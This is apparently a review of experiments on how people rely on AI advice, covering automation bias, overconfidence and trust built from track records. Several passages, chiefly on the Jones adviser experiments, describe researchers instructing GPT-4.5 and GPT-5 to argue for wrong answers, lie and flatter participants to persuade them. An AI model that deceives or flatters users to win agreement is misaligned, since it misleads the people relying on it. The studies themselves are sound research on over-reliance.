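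*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with suggestions from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion. The ratings were averages from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

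The result suggests that physicians still miss some errors without help. It doesn't show whether they resist errors better than they did in 2025, because both groups received the flawed suggestions. A newer model wouldn't necessarily change that, since the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The warning lights may also work less well in practice, where other models can make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and rate them as accurate.

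Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made on its own. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, saw answers with cited sources from an assistant called CORA, and answered again. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the 219 decisions in which CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer or gave the correct answer to a physician who was wrong.

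| First answer | CORA's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 17 |

When CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician abandoned that answer 35% of the time, and more often if they thought a cited source supported CORA. The physicians also failed to correct 36% of the mistakes that CORA's advice could have fixed. Because CORA was usually right, failing to follow its correct advice lost them more than three times as many correct answers as over-reliance did. By the same counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had copied every answer.

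## Confidence after wrong answers from an AI assistant

Physicians who received flawed AI suggestions had to find the mistakes in difficult diagnoses. By contrast, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in puzzles that most adults can check in seconds, and also asked people how confident they were in their answers. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions in advance.

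### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

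In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had the option of using a chat window running GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It matters little that GPT-4o is an older model, because the researchers decided which answers it gave.

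People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less. These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they did consult the assistant, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

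People consulted the assistant on just over half the puzzles. If having the assistant available made no difference on the other puzzles, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points among those who asked for advice, and wrong advice lowered it by about 27.

Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, averaged over correct and wrong advice, which was about five points more than people working alone. By the same calculation as for the quiz with Claude, the assistant would raise accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time.

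Confidence rose more than accuracy did with the assistant. At the end, people who had worked alone rated their overall confidence at 65.3 out of 100, and people who had the assistant rated theirs at 77.0. This 11.7-point difference is almost the same as in the quiz. Compared with their accuracy, people working alone were overconfident by about 20 points and people with the assistant by about 26, so roughly half the extra confidence matched a real gain in accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

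### What time pressure, payment and feedback changed

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone in these two experiments had the assistant for all but one puzzle, which provides the comparison without AI.

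| Experiment | Correct without the assistant | Correct with the assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Time pressure didn't clearly increase reliance on the assistant, though Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People with a time limit opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without one, and both groups followed wrong advice about equally often. The limit reduced accuracy by 13 points with the assistant and 14 without it.

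Under the time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when its advice was correct and 12.1% right when its advice was wrong. People who used it once or never got 34.0% right overall.

Payment and feedback had a larger effect. People who received both rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the assistant. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

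The experiment can't show whether payment or feedback did more, because the same people received both. Feedback showed people that the assistant was often wrong, which can change how much they rely on it even if they put no more effort into the puzzles. But knowing about the assistant's mistakes can't explain why these people also did much better on the puzzle they attempted without it. They were probably thinking harder, or had learned from their earlier mistakes that the obvious answer was wrong.

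Once people could solve most of the puzzles themselves, an assistant that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. With payment and feedback, it would have helped only if it was right more than about 53% of the time, compared with about 31% without payment and feedback. An assistant therefore has to be more reliable to help a user who is willing and able to work out the answer.

The third experiment also measured participants' confidence after each puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2 when the assistant was available and 77.5 when it was not, and was about the same whether the assistant's answer was right or wrong. Payment and feedback did not reliably change it. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

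### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call the behavior they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from "offloading", where someone delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), argue that it is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. The experiments test the much narrower claim that people often follow an assistant even when it is wrong.

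Shaw and Nave measured surrender using every case in the three experiments in which someone consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. People gave the same wrong answer 73.2% of the time, which counted as surrender. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

Like the agreement fraction, this measure counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. There may have been many, because the wrong advice was always the tempting answer and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. By the earlier estimate, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations in the first experiment, only about a third of the 80 in which people followed it.

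Following the assistant could also be reasonable given what people knew. Nobody told them it was wrong half the time, and their experience with ChatGPT probably suggested it was much more accurate. Suppose a person solves 46% of such puzzles alone, believes the assistant solves 90%, and expects their mistakes to be independent. By those estimates, only the assistant would be right on 48.6% of puzzles (0.54 × 0.90), and only the person on 4.6% (0.46 × 0.10). When just one of them was right, it would be the assistant 91% of the time. Even if the person knew the assistant was right only half the time, that figure would still be 54%.

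The best evidence for surrender is that people could easily have checked the answers. They could add 10 cents to $1.10 without estimating how reliable the assistant was. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, so many of those who followed it without these incentives could presumably have caught the mistakes too. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

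But people who weren't paid had little reason to check. They lost nothing by being wrong, and accepting an answer that is probably right saves effort. The results show that people often didn't check, but not that they were unable to judge the answers or trusted the assistant unreasonably. Telling some participants how often the assistant was wrong would be a better test. It would be accurate to call their behavior surrender if they kept following the assistant on puzzles they could easily check, even when offered a reward for correct answers.

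Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. Shaw worries that people who find AI reliable for one kind of task, such as coding, may come to trust it just as much for tasks it does badly.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

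A model can fail badly on small visual details in films, because few people write about them online. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked six questions about such details in five experiments with 3,132 people. One was about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and another was about the car that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The assistant, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. For instance, it gave Monica's car as a Fiat 500 or an Alfa Romeo, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

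Participants could suspend judgement by choosing "I don't know". The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as suspending judgement, but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. Shaw and Nave's experiments measured only whether people were right, so they couldn't show whether an assistant makes people less willing to admit they don't know.

In Study 1a, which had 314 participants, those without AI suspended judgement on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the assistant. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used answers recorded from it in advance. Among its 310 participants, the rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it. Neither study paid participants for correct answers.

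Studies 2 to 4 paid half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" did not change their pay. Studies 3 and 4 added a reminder of these rules to every question. Study 4 also showed the AI's answer automatically, so people couldn't avoid it.

| Study | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
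|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, without payment, people got 55% of the questions wrong on their own and 89% wrong with AI. About half of this increase came from questions on which they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the other half from questions they would otherwise have got right. The assistant therefore both encouraged people to guess and led them to lose at least 18 of the 28 correct answers per 100 questions that they would have given without it.

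Most people seem to have copied the assistant. In Study 2, people who received no payment asked for its advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions. Two of the assistant's 18 recorded answers contained something the researchers' marking scheme accepted, such as "green" for the turtle. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11%, close to what this group scored.

Showing the advice automatically made little difference to how often people said "I don't know". This is unsurprising, since nearly everyone asked for advice when it was optional. Still, the result suggests that an AI summary at the top of search results could have the same effect as a chatbot that the user chooses to open.

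### Confidence in the film answers

Study 2 was the only one of the five to measure confidence. Among people without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Without AI, they answered 28% of questions correctly, so on average they were well calibrated. With AI, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 66 points.

The gap is far larger than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people could work out the answers themselves and half the advice was correct. In the film experiments, many people had no opinion of their own to compare with the assistant's.

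Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough to reply. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and people just believe the answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected payment in cents is:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only when p is above 50%. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so they probably thought most of their answers were worth giving, and their mistake was to believe the assistant. Paid participants without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 but said "I don't know" only 21% of the time, so by this rule they also suspended judgement too rarely.

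Both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Based on the figures in the table, the group without AI lost an average of about 7 cents over six questions, and the group with AI lost about 38 cents.

### Paying for accuracy

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three studies, though they still did worse than people without AI. Paid participants asked for advice less often in Study 2 (on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44) and Study 3 (4.53 instead of 5.27). Asking less often can't explain the gain in Study 4, where the advice was always on the screen. Paid participants there must have overridden it more often, either by trusting their own memory or by looking elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people searched the web.

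The researchers preregistered the same prediction for all three studies: payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in each study. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative increase was much larger with AI, from 2% to 8%, but the rate without AI was still five times as high.

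Small payments therefore help, but they don't make people treat an unreliable assistant as unreliable. As in the fund experiment, people might take more care if more were at stake. But real decisions rarely come with a reminder beside every question that a wrong answer costs money. Unlike the paid group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, users also don't usually find out within seconds whether they were right.

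### A deliberately unreliable assistant

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable on these questions, but participants had no warning that the researchers had chosen them to make the model fail. Someone used to getting correct answers about films had good reason to expect another. The experiments show how people respond when an assistant they expect to be reliable is not, but not that they would trust one they knew to be bad.

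Three stronger models did much better on the same six questions when the researchers tested them in July 2026. By the researchers' marking scheme, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three right, got the turtle's colour wrong and declined to name a single animal for the bow of a pirate ship. All three failed the question about Monica's car. The leading models of December 2026 are newer still, so the 10% accuracy in Study 2 is a poor guide to how well someone would do with one of them.

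The five experiments did not test advice that was usually correct. If a model were right 95% of the time, users who said "I don't know" less often would usually be better off, since they would have a good answer to give. They would still need to hesitate over the other 5%, and they may not, since confidence ratings in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were no lower when the advice was wrong.

### Better scores and inflated estimates

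Outside such experiments, people mostly use assistants that help them. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They gave 246 participants 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had to send at least one message about each problem to an unmanipulated GPT-4o, and afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved.

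| | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, from an earlier study | 9.45 |
| People with GPT-4o | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o alone | 13.65 |
| What people with GPT-4o thought they had solved | 16.50 |
| What they thought GPT-4o would have solved alone | 17.74 |

GPT-4o raised people's scores by about three and a half problems, but they overestimated their new scores by about the same amount. This may be because they overestimated the model. As the last row of the table shows, people thought GPT-4o alone would have solved about four more problems than it did, and they put their own scores slightly below their estimate for the model. Someone who mostly follows a model and believes it solves nearly 18 problems will naturally expect to have solved 16 or 17, even without an inflated view of their own ability.

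Participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers (82.5 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (77.0). Discrimination, or how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, it was no better than chance.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people. Unlike the first, it had its own group without AI instead of relying on earlier data for comparison, and it paid people for judging their own performance accurately. Payment can make people reject more wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but it doesn't give them the information they need to estimate their score.

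People who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although the correlation was weak (0.21). Working with the AI also seemed to remove the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of weaker performers to overestimate themselves more than stronger ones do. The bottom group still overestimated their scores by more than the top group, but in the researchers' statistical model, optimism across the whole sample accounted for the difference.

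*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on confidence and AI, offers an explanation. People working without help can judge their ability partly from the quality of their work, because a beginner's essay usually reads as if a beginner wrote it. With AI, a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's, so its quality no longer shows how much the beginner understands.

Many users also do little to test the answers they get. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that people who stop after one prompt get less out of ChatGPT than they realize. A follow-up question about the reasoning might expose a mistake, or at least show that the answer is less certain than it looked.

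The size of the overestimate depends on how accurate the model is. If a newer model solved 19 of the 20 problems and people mostly followed it, an estimate of 16.5 would be too low. People could then look well calibrated, or even underconfident, without being any better at spotting mistakes.

### Speed, skill and different kinds of help

People can also overestimate how much time AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 1,237 people did simple tasks. They predicted that a task would take 43.3 seconds with AI, but it took 86.2. AI did not significantly reduce the average time, and it added 10 seconds on the easiest tasks because typing a request and reading the reply took longer than doing the work. People predicted their unaided times accurately and didn't expect a human helper to save them as much time, so their mistake was specific to AI rather than general optimism about their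 speed.

A good result with AI can also mislead people about what they could do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help in a board game with 100 who had none. Players with help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it, and rated their own performance higher. Once the help was gone, their advantage fell to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it.

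Research on other kinds of help found similar confusion before chatbots were common. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people, who often failed to notice how much outside help had contributed. They judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. The film experiments suggest that choice is not enough to prevent overconfidence when the help is wrong. In Study 2, people chose whether to consult the assistant, and their confidence still rose by 46 points.

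Help from AI can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people without support. Support for judgement alone made people overconfident, while support for both memory and judgement made them underconfident. One possible reason for the underconfidence is that people who do less of the work feel less entitled to be sure of the result, even when it is right.

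Both errors can affect how people use advice later. Cheatle and Banks note that underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. Overconfidence can lead people to rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied significantly less on an AI system than people who judged their performance accurately, and they made worse decisions. Someone who takes credit for a high score achieved with AI could therefore start rejecting good advice.

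## Repeated advice from accurate and inaccurate advisers

People might rely on a chatbot more sensibly if they found out how often it had been right. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined feedback with payment. Jones and colleagues tested feedback alone in four experiments, in which people consulted one adviser five times. The researchers varied how often the adviser was right and whether people found out.

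### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Was the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? (It was day 9.)

Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

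The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by defending the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The participant had confidently answered two of the four questions correctly and the other two incorrectly. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't tell them apart by counting how often the adviser agreed with them.

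In the fifth conversation, the adviser always contradicted the participant's first answer. The main measure was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

### Track records with and without feedback

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the adviser, whatever its record, was equally likely to be right or wrong about it.

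| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Students followed the adviser that had always been right significantly more often than the one that had always been wrong, but only when they received feedback.

Even with feedback, 61% of students followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Some of them might have switched anyway, because they were unsure of their first answers. The researchers treat a confidence of 0% as a pure guess, so the average rating of 21% on these questions corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. They estimate that roughly 40% of students would have switched by chance.

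In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Part of the rise in confidence was to be expected, because the researchers had picked questions with unusually low ratings, and such ratings tend to move back towards the average when people rate again. That doesn't explain the whole rise, since 76% is above the students' average for all 30 questions, which was about 65%.

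### Confident answers and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test for the adviser, because the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

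Some students had a conversation, as before. Others saw only one line from "the LLM assistant" stating which answer was supposedly correct.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

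Without feedback, students followed the adviser with the bad record slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while hints persuaded 17%. The arguments made a large difference, so students weren't just accepting whatever an AI told them.

Every switch in this experiment was a mistake. Feedback protected students whose adviser had a bad record, but two-thirds of those whose adviser had a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain of. These students had good reason to trust the adviser and could not have known that the researchers had told it to mislead them on the fifth question. A good record makes people more accurate as long as the adviser stays reliable, but it also makes the adviser's rare failures more harmful.

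Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls with evidence of error, rather than building up gradually. In Experiment 1, when the adviser that was never right contradicted students, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, without feedback, there was no such decline.

However, feedback also seems able to raise trust. In Experiment 3, students whose adviser had always been right followed its advice 67% of the time if they had received feedback and 38% if they had not. With about 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback could have made students more willing to defer because it showed that the adviser had been right, or because it showed that they themselves had been wrong about two answers they felt sure of.

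### GPT-5 against human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, with an average age of about 37. Each had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, and nobody told them which. The human advisers had answered the questions beforehand, and on 48% of questions they had to argue against their own answer. They were paid by the hour, whereas the best advisers in the quiz with Claude could win a bonus.

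Everyone received feedback, and advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The fifth question was again one the participant felt sure about (90% confidence on average), but this time half of the participants' answers were wrong. The adviser still contradicted the participant, so it was right about half the time.

Across all five conversations, people's final answers agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. These figures measure agreement, so they overstate both advisers' influence. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, 83% of people followed GPT-5 and 50% followed a human. In the fifth conversation, the adviser's record also mattered.

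| Adviser | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A perfect record raised reliability ratings far more for GPT-5 than for human advisers, for whom the difference was not significant. People still seem to have noticed the human advisers' records, because they reported fewer errors from those who had always been right.

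One possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Another is that human advisers got less credit for correct answers because they explained them badly. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears this and then learns that the adviser's answer was right may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky.

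GPT-5's lead in the first conversation probably had more to do with what it wrote than with people trusting AI more than humans in general. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Of the people with a human adviser, 53% thought they had been talking to an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as those who correctly guessed that their adviser was human.

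Ratings of trust also vary between studies. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* judged AI advisers more trustworthy than human ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett's study of everyday moral dilemmas, participants rated human advisers more trustworthy but found AI advice equally persuasive. The kind of question may explain part of this difference. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales, and a physics puzzle resembles that task more than a moral dilemma does.

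### Accuracy after the advice

In Experiment 4, people's first answers to the selected questions were 50% accurate by design. Their final answers were 69% accurate in the first four conversations and 61% accurate in the fifth. The advisers' answers were right about 75% of the time in the first four conversations, so people would have done slightly better there by copying every answer.

The more persuasive adviser did not produce the more accurate answers. In the fifth conversation, the adviser was right about half the time and always disagreed. If t is the share of people who switch when the adviser is right, and f the share who switch when it is wrong, then:

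accuracy after advice = ½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f)

The gain depends only on the gap between t and f, and not on how persuasive the adviser is overall.

| Adviser | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | Accuracy after advice (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 57% |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |

People with a human adviser therefore ended up about nine points more accurate, although with samples this size the difference could be chance. By the same arithmetic, people would do better with GPT-5 if it were right in more than about 70% of disagreements. That threshold is close to those from the quiz and the fund experiment, and an honest GPT-5 would almost certainly exceed it on these questions.

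Human advisers were worse at defending wrong answers partly because they often knew the answers were wrong. They succeeded 26% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer they had originally rejected, compared with 43% when they had chosen the wrong answer themselves. GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had abandoned 4.6% of the wrong answers it was told to defend.

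### Why conversation doesn't reveal accuracy

Without feedback, people can judge an adviser only against what they already believe. Suppose that a person answers a share q of two-option questions correctly, that the adviser answers a share a correctly, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If q is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 whatever the value of a, so someone who is right half the time will agree equally often with good and bad advisers. If q is 0.9, they will agree with a perfect adviser 90% of the time and with one that is always wrong 10% of the time. People can therefore assess a chatbot on subjects they know well, but they mostly consult it on other subjects. The students got 49% of the questions right, so they could learn almost nothing about an adviser's accuracy from how often they agreed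 with it.

Arguments could in principle give people more information about an adviser than agreement does. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues cite, people guessed the dates of historical events and could assess advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 obviously knows little history. A choice between two answers reveals less about what an adviser knows, and a chatbot can make a poor answer sound reasonable by explaining it well.

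People sometimes recognized false arguments. The AI advisers persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. These figures combine the first and fifth conversations from all four experiments, excluding those in which the adviser's record could have affected the result. The gap between the two rates was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point for those who had been 50% confident.

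Most of this advantage came from people who were confident in a correct answer, because they became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. But confidence offers limited protection, since answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time, partly because of the choice of deceptive questions. One-line hints gave the truth no advantage, so people seem to have needed to see an argument to find its flaws.

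In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, students followed the adviser that was always right 83% of the time and the one that was always wrong 53% of the time. They also reported afterwards that the accurate adviser had made fewer errors. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally often. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the inaccurate adviser was unreliable.

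Students also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, those whose adviser was never right thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Someone using a chatbot that promotes a bank's own funds could likewise mistake biased advice for honest errors.

### Flattery and willingness to think

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking a sample of its labels against those of two human readers. Compliments, such as telling people that their logic was great, were the tactic most consistently linked to persuasion. When the AI's first message included one, the odds that the person ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. For someone with a 70% chance of agreeing without a compliment, that would mean a chance of about 85% with one.

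This doesn't show that flattery works, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. An adviser may compliment people who already seem open to its view. The researchers adjusted for the person's opening message, but that may not capture everything the model responded to. Flattery can't explain most of the AI's success either. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, yet GPT-5 was still far more persuasive than the human advisers.

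In the first three experiments, students also completed a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded. The adviser persuaded students about four percentage points less often for each standard deviation they scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Feedback had a much larger effect in Experiment 3, where students who had learned of the errors made by the adviser with the bad record were 27 points less likely to follow it.

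Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but were no harder to persuade. Few of the students were real experts, and only 3% of the ratings were at the highest level. Taking a physics course may help someone find the right answer without helping them refute a fluent argument for a wrong one.

### How much people learn from feedback

People can learn from feedback and still learn slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed for each task. After each of ten rounds per task, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian rule:

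expected accuracy = (S × prior estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S is the strength of the person's prior belief, measured as a number of imagined earlier answers. Someone might expect an AI to be right 80% of the time and hold this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. After four failures, their estimate under the rule would fall to (10 × 0.8) ÷ 14, or 57%. People in the experiment changed their estimates only about half as much as they would have under the rule, which would leave this person at about 69%. Strong expectations from earlier chatbot use could therefore partly explain why students kept following an adviser that had failed four times.

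The average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. The rest moved almost as far as the rule required. Some people may have ignored the feedback, while others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

Expectations also carried over between tasks. People whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates three to four points higher. This is reasonable if an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the reliability of generative AI is uneven and hard to predict. A model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar, and a small change in wording can turn a right answer into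 a wrong one.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a 2026 experiment that tested whether mistakes on easy tasks warn people about this unevenness. People used an AI tool less after seeing more errors, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

Rare errors are the hardest to learn about. Jones and colleagues used advisers that were always right, right half the time or never right, and people who get feedback can tell these apart within a few questions. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance. After ten correct answers, a user can't tell which of the two they have, or when the first mistake will come.

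### How far the results apply

The finding that people need feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. None of the four experiments paid people for correct answers. People with money at stake might argue harder or notice more contradictions, although small payments gave only limited protection in the film experiments. Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor test of how people respond to a chatbot they have used for months.

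The bigger limitation, as in the quiz with Claude, is that the advisers had to defend assigned answers. A student who copied an honest model's answers would have scored far above the 49% that students scored alone. On questions like these, high initial trust would usually help, though it looks dangerous in the experiments. It becomes over-reliance when people also trust models on questions that models answer badly, or trust a chatbot whose operator wants to mislead them.

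### Which everyday uses give feedback

Chatbot users sometimes get quick feedback on an answer. A programmer can run the code and see whether it crashes, and anyone can check a sum with a calculator. But a program can run without errors and still produce the wrong result, so the programmer also has to test it on cases where the right result is known.

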